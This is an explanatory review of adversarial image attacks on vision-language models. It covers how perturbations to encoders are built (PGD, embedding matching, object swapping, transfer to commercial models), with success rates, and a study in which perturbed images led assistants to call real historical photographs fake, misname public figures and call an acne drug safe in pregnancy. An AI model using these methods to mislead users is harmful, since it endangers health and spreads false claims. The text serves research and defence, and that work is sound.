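# Adversarial inputs that target perception, reasoning and output in vision-language models

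## How a vision-language model processes an image, and what it means to attack one stage

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts, and software agents use them to act on screenshots. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the model give a wrong answer, or a specific answer the attacker wants. In an image, the alteration may be noise too faint to notice or readable text, such as a misleading label. Since a VLM processes an image in several steps, researchers often describe an attack by the step they expect it to break: the model's perception of the image, its reasoning, or the output it writes. Whether these steps fail in different ways is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "attacking a step" means.

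### From pixels to an answer

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that appears in many of the experiments, can take a photograph and a question about it as input. It first cuts a colour photograph of 448 × 448 pixels into 1,024 patches of 14 × 14 pixels each. A vision encoder, a transformer with 32 layers, turns each patch into a vector of 1,280 numbers. These layers mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of fur can also carry information about the dog around it. A connector (some papers write "merger" or "projector") then combines each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring vectors and converts the result into the 3,584-number format that the language model uses for words. This produces 256 visual tokens. *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives these sizes for the model it attacks.

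The visual tokens then enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) puts it. The language decoder, which has 28 layers in this model, processes the image tokens and the question together and assigns a probability to each of 152,064 possible next tokens. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Some models use the same loop to write a chain of thought before they answer, so the answer depends on the reasoning text as well as on the image. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes separate thinking and non-thinking variants of this model's successor.

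Most vision encoders are trained by matching images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity between each image's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowers it for the N² − N wrong combinations. After training, the vector for a photograph of a dog lies near the vector for the words "a photo of a dog". Many VLMs reuse an encoder from this family, which matters to attackers.

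Designs vary around this plan. LLaVA, an early VLM, used a single trained matrix as its connector (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). Qwen3-VL also takes features from three further depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three decoder layers, so an attacker who wants to control all the visual information the decoder receives has to control four streams of visual tokens. Some recent production models, including Gemma 4 12B, have no separate vision encoder. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) describes how such models feed pixel patches to the decoder through a lightweight embedding. It is therefore not obvious what "an attack on the encoder" would mean for them.

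Even where a model's parts are separate, perception, reasoning and output don't each belong to one part, because the decoder contributes to all three. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for specialised attention heads, the parallel units through which a transformer layer relates tokens to one another. They trained small classifiers on head activity recorded while six models answered sub-questions, each labelled with one of eight functions such as recognising objects or doing arithmetic. Fewer than 7% of heads identified a function with more than 90% accuracy. Suppressing the specialised heads hurt performance far more than suppressing the same number of random heads, so the specialisation is real. But heads for visual recognition and for inference were both in the decoder, and some heads served several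 functions. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) reports a similar pattern across layers, with early decoder layers attending mostly to visual tokens and later ones to text, and notes that the perception and reasoning layers may overlap.

Reasoning and output are also hard to separate. According to *From Perception to Integration* (2026), when a question combines several visual judgments, the answer can often be read from the model's internal state before the model stops reasoning. The text generated after that point may do little to determine the answer.

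### Small changes within a budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as ordinary inputs plus "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that make a model answer wrongly with high confidence. "Small" needs a number. Write the image as x, a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the perturbation as δ. The usual rule is

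‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no single value may change by more than the perturbation budget ε, though every value may change by that much at once. An ordinary digital image stores 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so ε = 1/255 lets each value move by one level and ε = 4/255 by four, or 1.6% of the full range. Some papers use decimals instead, and a budget of 0.05 is about 13/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes can affect a network. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by ε·m·n. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the size of the image. The photograph above has 602,112 values, so at ε = 4/255 the sum can move by about 9,400 times m. Random noise of the same size barely moves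 the sum, because its contributions cancel on average. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that most behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply, and a one-step attack based on it reliably fooled a wide variety of models. They also noted that more strongly nonlinear designs can be much less vulnerable.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it, the update is

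xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵗ, y)) )

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, moves each pixel value by α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. It typically repeats these steps for a few dozen to a few hundred rounds.

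This version is untargeted, meaning that the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, y is the answer the attacker wants, L measures the distance from it, and the plus sign becomes a minus. Targeted attacks are much harder. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) ran both kinds against the encoders of four open VLMs. At a budget of 0.05, at least 93% of untargeted attacks changed the description of the image, as judged by a language model. Targeted attacks, which tried to make the model describe a particular other image, worked in 2% to 41% of cases, depending on the model.

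A failed PGD attack does not prove that a model is robust, because an attack that uses a different loss may succeed. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but the conjecture concerns one fixed loss, and their images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs. Earlier attempts to make a VLM perceive a chosen target image had little success at 4/255 or below. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) matched the visual tokens of the two images position by position and achieved complete replacement in 38.2% of 469 image pairs at 4/255. They concluded that the old threshold had reflected the weakness of the attacks.

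### Access, transfer and the meaning of success

PGD needs gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the target model's weights. A white-box attacker has these weights, while a black-box attacker has at most the model's answers. An attacker can also have partial access. Zini and colleagues needed only the vision encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the models they tested, and companies often publish encoders or reuse public ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveyed 65 works in detail and counted 36 that assumed black-box access and 16 that assumed white-box access.

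Attackers who lack access to a model's gradients most often rely on transfer. They compute the perturbation on a substitute model, typically a CLIP encoder, and hope that it also works on the target. It can work because different networks often fail on the same altered input, as researchers had noticed by 2014, and it is more likely to work when the target contains a similar encoder. But transfer also weakens the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier of small photographs to resist PGD, and it kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack but 64% under transferred ones. Zhang and colleagues note that transfer attacks in the VLM literature mostly use budgets of 8/255 to 16/255. A white-box result at 4/255 therefore measures how sensitive a model is, but is weak evidence of what an outsider could do to a commercial service.

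Attacks on a model's wording rely on another device, teacher forcing. Suppose the attacker wants the caption "A coconut.", which is three tokens long. The attack computes the probability of "A" given the image, then of "coconut" given the image and the word "A", then of the full stop given everything before it. It supplies the earlier words itself, whatever the model would have written. For a target of K tokens the loss is

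L = −(1/K) · Σₖ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, image, question)

and the attack adjusts the pixels to lower it. All K terms come from a single pass through the model, which makes the method convenient. The weakness is that no one supplies the words at test time. If the model opens with "Two dogs", the high probability of "coconut" after "A" never comes into play. The average can also hide a weak link: a loss of 0.5 over three tokens is compatible with a probability of only 22% for one of them, if the other two are nearly certain.

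The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. It has no standard definition, and the choice of definition can affect the reported rate more than the attack itself does. Zhang and colleagues counted a success only if the model named the target object, confirmed its presence and denied that the original object was there, each in a separate conversation. Their 38.2% rate uses that strict standard, while the rate on the confirmation question alone was 80.6%. The gap can be far wider. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) found that perturbed images disturbed 66.4% of answers, but only 0.756% contained any trace of the attacker's chosen content.

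### Three meanings of "attacking a stage"

Saying that an attack "targets perception" can refer to where the attacker altered the input, to the internal quantity the attack optimised, or to the failure point, which is the stage where processing goes wrong in a way that decides the answer. An attack often targets perception in one of these senses but not in the others.

Most attacks on VLMs alter the image, but they do not have to. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which studies robot-control models, extends attacks to all three stages of the pipeline. The closest earlier work it cites swapped entities in a model's written reasoning, which leaves the image unchanged and introduces the disturbance at the reasoning stage.

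An attacker chooses which quantity to optimise separately from where to change the input, so classifying attacks only by where the input changes can group different attacks together. Zhang and colleagues ran two attacks on Qwen3-VL that changed the same pixels under the same budget. One computed its loss on the visual tokens entering the decoder, and the other on the decoder's output text, with teacher forcing. At a budget of 4/255, the token attack met the strict standard in 38.2% of pairs and the output attack in about 24%.

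Finding the failure point is harder, since the attacker does not choose it. Arokiaraj and colleagues took 200 photographs and tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B write "A coconut." with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They first ran PGD on the vision encoder alone, with no text prompt, then refined the perturbation with a second run through the whole model, with the caption teacher-forced. The encoder run reached its goal, a loss below 0.5, on 47 images. When the model then generated text freely, the target word appeared for 38 of these images but not for the other 9. Since the encoder attack had met its goal on all 47, the difference must arise after the encoder, and Arokiaraj and colleagues place it in the decoder.

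The evidence for that placement is weaker than the counts make it seem, because it comes from one model and one target phrase, and the internal-state readings correlate with the outcome but don't establish its cause. The second run also targeted the decoder's output, so the 38 successes can't be attributed to the encoder attack alone. Still, the nine failures are enough to support the narrower claim that an attack can meet its objective at the encoder without changing the answer.

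### Noise and legible content

The attacks described so far perturb pixels in ways people barely notice. An attacker can also add content that anyone can see, such as a printed word, a wrong label, a logo or an irrelevant chart. ε is not a useful limit on these attacks, because the pixels under a printed word may change completely. The attacker needs no gradients, only a guess about what will mislead the model. The added content may be true but irrelevant (a semantic distractor), or it may work by suggesting an official or expert source (an authority cue).

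The usual expectation is that the two kinds of input affect different stages. Jain and colleagues trace the effect of pixel noise to the encoder, which inherits the known weaknesses of image classifiers, and list attacks with text in the image among those that exploit the decoder's tendency to follow instructions. The hypothesis is that noise disrupts perception, legible content disrupts reasoning, and perturbations optimised on the wording or length of the answer disrupt output. If so, a model under noise should misname the object even when asked only what the picture shows. A model misled by a label should still be able to describe the scene and copy out the label, and go wrong only when it has to decide how much to trust the label.

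One reason to doubt so clean a division is that legible text also has to pass through perception. Ge and colleagues trained a small decoder with and without a pretrained vision encoder and tested it on digits in answers about documents. With the encoder, access to the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90%. Without the encoder, the gain was 2 to 3 points. Larger encoder-free models learn to read, but in the small one nearly all of this ability came from the encoder. A false label can mislead only a model that reads it, so a model that reads text poorly might resist such attacks even if it doesn't reason well.

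## Changing what the vision encoder reports

Most attacks on perception change pixels so that the vision encoder produces the wrong vectors. The language decoder then describes what those vectors represent, so the attacker never needs the decoder's weights. In the most common form, embedding matching, the attacker alters one photograph until its encoding resembles that of another.

### Matching one image to another

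The attacker chooses a source image, which will carry the perturbation, and a target image, which shows what the model should describe. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, state the objective in essentially this form:

maximise over δ: (1/m) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(T(x + δ)), fⱼ(T′(z)) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the source, z is the target, f₁ to fₘ are public encoders, and T and T′ are random crops or similar transformations. The cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

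Each round of the attack crops both images at random, resizes the crops and runs them through every encoder. It averages the similarities between the two crops' embeddings across the encoders, computes how each source pixel affects that average, and adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it. It then clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget to the maximum allowed, as in PGD. A few hundred rounds are usually enough. Random cropping makes the perturbation less dependent on exact pixel alignment, and using several encoders makes it less dependent on the quirks of any one of them.

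A faint pattern can change a vision encoder's output because many small, coordinated changes to pixel values add up, an effect Goodfellow and colleagues described. CLIP encoders commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. If a feature is a weighted sum of those values, with weights of size 0.001, moving every value by 8/255 (about 0.031) in the direction of its weight's sign moves the feature by about 4.7. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically move it by about 0.012, or 1/388 as much, because their total grows only with the square root of the number of values.

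Embedding matching must move hundreds of features at once with a single perturbation. The sign patterns that best move each feature conflict, which is probably part of why moving an encoding to a chosen target is harder than moving it away from its original position.

### Erasing the picture

An untargeted attack only has to move the encoder's output away from what it would be for the clean image. *Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced one called VT-Attack, whose loss has three parts. The first moves each visual token away from its clean value. The second moves each token away from the centre of its cluster, because tokens from the same object tend to form a cluster, and a token can move a long way while staying near its own. The third makes the encoder's summary vector for the whole image (the class token) less similar to the correct caption.

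Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 1,000 steps per image, and asked eight VLMs for captions. They used the CLIP score to measure how well each caption matched the original photograph, with a higher score meaning a better match. The attack lowered LLaVA's score from 31.9 to 20.3, while faint random noise lowered it only to 31.7. After the attack, a picture of a dog on the ground was captioned "a person holding a cellphone". Moving the tokens away from their clean values was enough to lower LLaVA's score to 20.8, so the more elaborate loss added little.

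Because the attack does not depend on the user's question, it also works on questions the attacker did not anticipate. On the VLM Otter, Wang and colleagues counted wrong answers in 91% of captioning attempts, 72% of simple questions and 83% of requests for detail. An attack that optimised the pixels through the whole model reached 81% on captions but only 14% on simple questions and 17% on requests for detail.

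Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, found that a simpler loss works better. VEAttack minimises only the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed patch tokens, the vectors for individual regions of the image. They ran it for 100 steps on a CLIP encoder and tested three models on 500 images, using CIDEr to score how closely the models' captions agreed with captions written by people. The average score fell from 104.8 on clean images to 9.8 at a budget of 2/255 and 5.8 at 4/255. In the same comparison, VT-Attack ran for ten times as many steps and reduced the average to 49.3 and 18.0.

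Much of the gain comes from which vectors the attack targets and how it measures distance. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 2/255, the CIDEr score was 43.6 after an attack on the class token and 10.8 after an attack on the patch tokens. LLaVA passes only patch tokens to its decoder, so an attack on the class token affects the decoder indirectly. When Euclidean distance replaced cosine similarity, the score was 46.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance lets the attack concentrate its changes in a few dimensions to which the connector may be insensitive.

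They also prove that a connector can't absorb the damage, provided that it is a single matrix W:

‖change in the decoder's visual tokens‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖change in the encoder's patch tokens‖

σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and the result assumes that it is above zero. The guarantee is narrow. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer connector, which the theorem does not cover, and a bound on the size of a change does not settle whether the answer changes. The measured drop in captions is much better evidence than the proof.

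The drop also depends on the task. At 4/255, average accuracy on VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, fell from 66.2% to 36.3%, a serious drop but far smaller than the collapse in captioning. Mei and colleagues' explanation is that the models attend more to the instruction and less to the image when they answer questions than when they write captions. Another possible explanation is that a language model can guess the answers to many of these questions without the picture. If so, the drop in question-answering accuracy understates how much visual information the attack removed.

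### Steering with very small changes

Targeted attacks do much worse, and a larger perturbation budget did not always help in tests by Zini and colleagues. As the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.20 (about 13/255 to 51/255), success stayed near 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision, which they describe as highly robust, and went from 41% to 47% and then to 46% on Granite-Vision.

A single attack is weak evidence for that conclusion, as results on Qwen models show. Zini and colleagues minimised the mean squared error between two embeddings for 50 steps and succeeded with 9.2% of image pairs at 13/255 on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Zhang and colleagues ran their token-matching attack for 500 steps on the 7-billion-parameter version and achieved complete replacement, a stricter standard, in 33.0% of pairs at 4/255. The models and image pairs differ, so the comparison is rough, but the second attack succeeded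 more often with less than a third of the perturbation budget.

As the perturbation grows, the newer Qwen3-VL starts describing the target well before it stops describing the source. At 2/255, the model confirmed in 35.0% of pairs that the target object was present, but only 8.7% met the strict standard for complete replacement. At 8/255, the figures were 98.3% and 64.4%. In between, the model often blends the two images into one plausible scene, which Zhang and colleagues call semantic fusion. In one dog-to-cat pair that counted as a complete replacement, Qwen3-VL described the target's tabby cat lying on the source's sunlit stone steps.

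An attack can remove the source object from a model's answers without installing the target, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues adapted PA-Attack, an existing untargeted method, to aim at a target image. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, it led the model to deny the source object in 31% of pairs and to name the target in fewer than 1%. Their attack on the output text often got the model to confirm the target but seldom to deny the source.

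However, matching every token doesn't seem to be necessary. When Zhang and colleagues left the main stream out of the objective and matched only the three streams that Qwen3-VL takes from intermediate depths of its encoder, complete replacement at 4/255 rose from 38.2% to 50.1% of pairs. Matching only the main stream gave 12.6%. Perhaps 500 steps achieve more when the perturbation has fewer constraints to satisfy, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

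Attacks on video needed even smaller perturbations. At 1/255, Zhang and colleagues achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of 128 video pairs, while the same budget produced almost none on still images. Some of the gap may be because the videos came from a different dataset. The number of visual tokens probably doesn't explain it, since success at 2/255 varied by less than 8 percentage points as the count rose from 896 to 4,480.

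These white-box results also assume that nobody compresses or resizes the altered file. Zhang and colleagues argue that the larger budgets common in the literature include the extra perturbation needed to survive such processing and to transfer to other models. Their attack failed to converge within 500 steps on LLaVA-1.5, so the results don't show that every VLM is this fragile.

### Swapping one object

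An attack that matches one whole image to another replaces the whole scene. To make the model mistake only a dog for a cat, an attacker has to change the dog's tokens and leave the others alone, which is difficult because attention has already mixed information across the image. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore targets value vectors, which hold the content that each token passes to the others inside an attention layer. The paper reports that in one CLIP encoder, value vectors from the last layer kept more local detail than the encoder's final patch tokens. The best match between any region and the word "dog" had a similarity of 0.28 with value vectors and 0.22 with patch tokens. For "horse" the figures were 0.33 and 0.25.

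V-Attack first refines the value vectors with an extra round of self-attention. It scores each one against the source word and keeps those above the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. Then it adjusts the pixels to raise

Σ over the kept regions [ similarity to "cat" − similarity to "dog" ]

with several public encoders and a fresh crop at each step. Nie and colleagues report success rates 36% higher on average than those of earlier methods, across open models and GPT-4o. Their scoring gave half credit for a partial change, so the rates aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' strict standard. The average also reflects the whole method, including the choice of regions by text, and is only indirect evidence that value vectors are the better thing to attack.

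An attack that swaps one object for another can still fail when the model is asked further questions. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that moves an image's class token towards the encoding of a phrase. In one case, the phrase described a safety helmet, which was meant to replace a number on a person in the photograph. The model reported a helmet, but when asked which part of the person was visible, it answered that a head was visible, which the photograph did not show. A phrase such as "a helmet" specifies no position or background, and helmets usually appear on heads. In another case, the attack was meant to replace a man's phone with boxing gloves, but the model still described him as concentrating on the phone.

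Jang and colleagues address this by building a target image that agrees with the rest of the scene. A segmentation model finds the object, an image generator paints the replacement in its place, and the attack matches the patch tokens of the edited picture. To measure the effect, they wrote 1,001 questions about 100 photographs. The answers to about half should stay the same after the swap, and the rest should change. An answer scored 1 if it was at least as close to the answer for the edited picture as to the answer for the original.

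On LLaVA-1.5 at 16/255, the phrase-based attack scored 0.607 on one measure of word overlap, and the edited target image scored 0.625 with the same optimiser. The score reached 0.768 only with a new optimiser, which also pushes the tokens away from the original image and varies the transformations. At 4/255, the edited target with the original optimiser scored lower than the phrase, at 0.383 against 0.435. The examples are good evidence that a coherent target yields more coherent answers, but most of the measured improvement came from the new optimiser.

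### Reaching commercial models

Attacks on commercial models must rely on transfer. M-Attack, an earlier method, matched one random crop of the source to one random crop of the target in each round. Zhao and colleagues found that its gradients in successive rounds were almost unrelated, even when the crops shared most of their pixels. A transformer encoder cuts its input into a fixed grid, so shifting a crop slightly changes the contents of every patch. Cropping the target adds to the problem by changing the objective each round.

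Their successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradient over ten source crops, crops the target only lightly, and adds two auxiliary images with similar content to the target. It also carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds. If each crop's gradient is a shared direction plus noise of variance σ², the noise variance after averaging K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

where ρ is the average correlation between the noise in different crops. With ten crops, the noise falls to 10% of its original variance if ρ is 0, but only to 28% if ρ is 0.2. In practice, the similarity between gradients in successive rounds rose from about zero to about 0.2.

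Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations on four CLIP encoders and sent the images to current commercial models. At 16/255, success rose from 40% with M-Attack to 60% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 85% to 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also varied the budget on five models with 100 image pairs, and repeated the largest budget with 1,000 pairs:

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
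|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The figures from 100 pairs are noisy. For the same nominal setting, different experiments in the paper give 60%, 68% and 69% on GPT-6 Astra, and from 58% to 76% on GPT-6 Luna. The 1,000-pair column is more reliable. "Success" means that a judging model scored the match with the target above 0.3, which is a fairly loose standard. When Zhao and colleagues required the answer to contain every keyword people had chosen for the target, the success rates at 16/255 were 20% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

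The perturbations are sometimes visible. People who knew that some images had been perturbed identified 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and they seldom mistook clean images for altered ones.

Visual reasoning gave little protection. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases against GPT-o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. Zhao and colleagues give examples in which the model flagged suspicious artefacts. In one, it marked the centre of the picture as uncertain and zoomed in to inspect it, but its final answer was still close to the target image. These selected examples show that the model can flag an artefact and still answer wrongly, but they don't show how often it flags one.

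### Why perturbations transfer

The best-tested explanation for why perturbations transfer between models is that the models share an encoder. Wang and colleagues computed a perturbation on OpenAI's CLIP encoder that misled LLaVA, Otter, LLaMA-Adapter and OpenFlamingo, which all use that encoder but connect it to their decoders differently. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations made on standard CLIP at 8/255 cut LLaVA's caption score from 115.5 to 3.7. Even at 16/255, perturbations had little effect on two models with other encoders, lowering mPLUG-Owl2's score from 132.3 to 124.9 and Qwen-VL's from 138.5 to 131.2. But an attacker who has the target's own encoder is close to having white-box access, so these results explain the easiest cases of transfer and leave transfer to commercial models unexplained.

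Zhao and colleagues emphasise patch size, which differs between encoders. Perturbations made with two encoders that use 32-pixel patches had a 70% success rate on Claude 3.7 and 59% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With two 14-pixel encoders, the rates were 6% and 92%. Mixing patch sizes worked on both models, with rates of 67% and 97%. The cause of the pattern for Claude is uncertain because outsiders don't know what encoder it uses. Coarser perturbations might simply survive the service's image processing better. Tests between public encoders give the patch-size explanation little support. Perturbations from a 14-pixel CLIP model transferred about equally well to another 14-pixel CLIP model (a score of 0.40) and to two 16-pixel ones (0.45 and 0.40).

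How an encoder was trained may matter more. The same tests included DINOv2, a family of encoders trained on images without captions. Perturbations made on CLIP transferred poorly to DINOv2 (scores of 0.09 to 0.27), while perturbations transferred better in the other direction (0.21 to 0.45). Attacks made with only two DINOv2 encoders succeeded on GPT-4o 91% of the time. Transfer therefore doesn't require a surrogate trained to match images with captions, although most attackers use one.

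Another explanation is that a perturbation transfers when it changes features that many encoders share, rather than exploiting the weaknesses of one. Mei and colleagues tested a version of this with adversarially trained encoders, which are harder to fool. Perturbations made on one such encoder cut the caption score of MiniGPT-4, which uses a different encoder, from 96.7 to 8.9, while those made on standard CLIP cut it to 55.2. They also found that standard CLIP's patch tokens moved more when the perturbation came from the adversarially trained encoder. They infer that a robust encoder forces the attacker to find broadly destructive changes. The measurements fit that account, but larger movements could accompany better transfer without explaining it, and the researchers did not identify which features had moved.

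M-Attack-V2 is based on a related idea, that averaging over crops keeps the directions that affect many encoders and discards the rest. Without the extra crops, success fell from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna. Both drops are consistent with this idea, but success on Luna varied by more than 14 points between repeated runs of the full method. The advantage over the original M-Attack is clearer, at 53% against 28% on Astra over 1,000 pairs, but it reflects several changes, including a new set of encoders. A cleaner test would be to train encoders that differ only in patch size, data or training objective, and measure how well perturbations transfer between them.

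## What deployed models say about images they misperceive

Most of the transfer tests above asked commercial models to describe a picture. People also ask these models whether a photograph is real, who is in it or whether a medicine is safe, and some people act on the answers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested what deployed models answer when an attacker has altered the image.

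In one test, researchers perturbed a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause major birth defects, to match the encoding of Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women. They then asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode, whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. ChatGPT answered that it was generally safe, which is correct for Natalben. The model had misidentified the product, and sound reasoning from that error led to dangerous advice.

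The researchers call this authority laundering, because an attacker's false claim reaches the user as the judgement of a trusted assistant. It differs from attacks that use logos or journal layouts to sway the model itself. They argue that training a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests can't prevent it, since the model already answers honestly about what it perceives. That seems right when the model gives only a one-line verdict, but an honest model can also name the product it thinks it is looking at, and a user who read "Natalben" under a picture of a Roaccutane box would have a chance to notice the mistake.

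### An attacker with perfect control

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues use a "perception oracle", an imagined attacker with complete control over what the model perceives, to plan their attacks. The user sees a source image, while the model receives a different image, the target, with no trace of the source. The attacker chooses both images, and in some settings the question too, and the model answers honestly about the target. A real perturbation only approximates this, so the oracle is an upper bound. If the oracle can't elicit an answer from the model, neither can any real attack that works by changing what the model perceives.

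Even the oracle can't make a model with access to the news reply "Elon Musk died today" when a user asks who died today, because no picture makes that an honest answer given what the model can look up. An attacker who also writes the question can get around this. In the study's example, people see the source image, a headline announcing a billionaire's death, while the model perceives the target image, a photograph of Musk. When asked "who is it?", Grok, the assistant on the social network X, named Musk, which was correct for the target. Anyone who reads that reply under the headline will conclude that Musk has died, although Grok never said that anyone had.

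The bound applies only to attacks on perception. An attacker who optimises a perturbation on the decoder's output text can target words that no honest description of any image would contain.

### Real events called fake

The researchers used a basic attack. They ran PGD for 15,000 steps against several public CLIP encoders, matching the input's embedding to that of a target image or phrase. Most tests used a budget of 8/255. The models they tested came out between April 2025 and April 2026, and most now have newer versions.

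The history test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Each photograph was perturbed towards the phrase "fake news", and each of six models was asked to verify it five times. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview answered "fake" all 40 times, Grok 4.2 39 times, GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick 27 times each, Qwen 3.6 Plus 19 times and Claude Opus 4.6 15 times.

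Some models gave different verdicts on the same photograph in different runs. Every model answered "fake" at least once in five tries on seven of the eight photographs. Claude gave only 15 "fake" answers in total, so it must have given both verdicts on at least five of the photographs.

GPT-4o-mini decided which answers counted as successes, but the criterion is not entirely clear. The study defines success in one place as calling the event fake and in another as calling the image fake. A perturbed photograph is arguably fake. ChatGPT said of the moon landing image that "this image appears altered / synthetic rather than an authentic photo". In a separate test, the researchers showed several models an original image next to its perturbed version, and all of them could tell from the visible noise which one had been manipulated.

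Some of the "fake" verdicts may come from models that recognised the event and noticed the noise, rather than misperceived the image. Perturbing the same photographs towards an unrelated phrase would show how many. The verdict misleads the user either way, but the history test is weaker evidence than the medicine test that a model is answering honestly about the image it perceives. The history test also covers only eight photographs, and repeating each question five times doesn't enlarge that sample.

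### Hiding a face and replacing it

The identity test is larger and easier to interpret. The researchers started with photographs of ten public figures, including Beyoncé, Jackie Chan and Donald Trump, and perturbed each one towards each of the other nine, which gave 90 altered images. They then asked four models who was in each picture. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which decline to identify people in photographs. The table shows these results beside those of the history test.

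| Model | Called real events fake | Named the target person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | excluded | excluded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | excluded | excluded |

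Hiding an identity was much easier than replacing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to name the real person in 76 of the 90 images but named the target in only 20. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts any answer that fails to name the real person as an untargeted success, including a wrong guess or no name at all. The rest probably comes from the geometry of the encodings. To hide a face, a perturbation only has to move the encoding out of the small region that the model associates with that person, and nearly every direction leads out of it. To replace the face, it has to move the encoding into the target's region, which is also small, and an attacker who works with public encoders can aim only roughly at that region in a production model. A perturbation that misses has usually still moved the encoding out of the real person's region, so it hides that person without replacing them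 with anyone in particular.

If this explanation is right, replacement should work better between people whose encodings start out close together. The results tend to support this, since targeted success was higher when the source and target had the same gender. It was lowest, at 23%, when the attack tried to replace a man with a woman. But the test included only four women and six men, and the researchers note that pose, camera angle and skin tone may also have affected the results.

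Replacement also needs a fairly large perturbation. At 4/255, targeted success was close to zero on all four models, and it was substantially higher at 16/255 than at 8/255, the size used in the main test. Running the attack longer raised success mainly during the first 10,000 steps. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, success fell slightly after that, perhaps because the perturbation had begun to fit details of the CLIP encoders that Gemini doesn't share.

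### Text that survives the perturbation

Images with prominent text were harder to attack. A medicine box shows its name in large letters, and Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues had to raise the perturbation limit to 32/255, four times their usual limit. This lets each pixel value change by up to an eighth of the full range. At that limit, the Roaccutane photograph misled five of the six models tested, in all five runs of each. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and warned against it.

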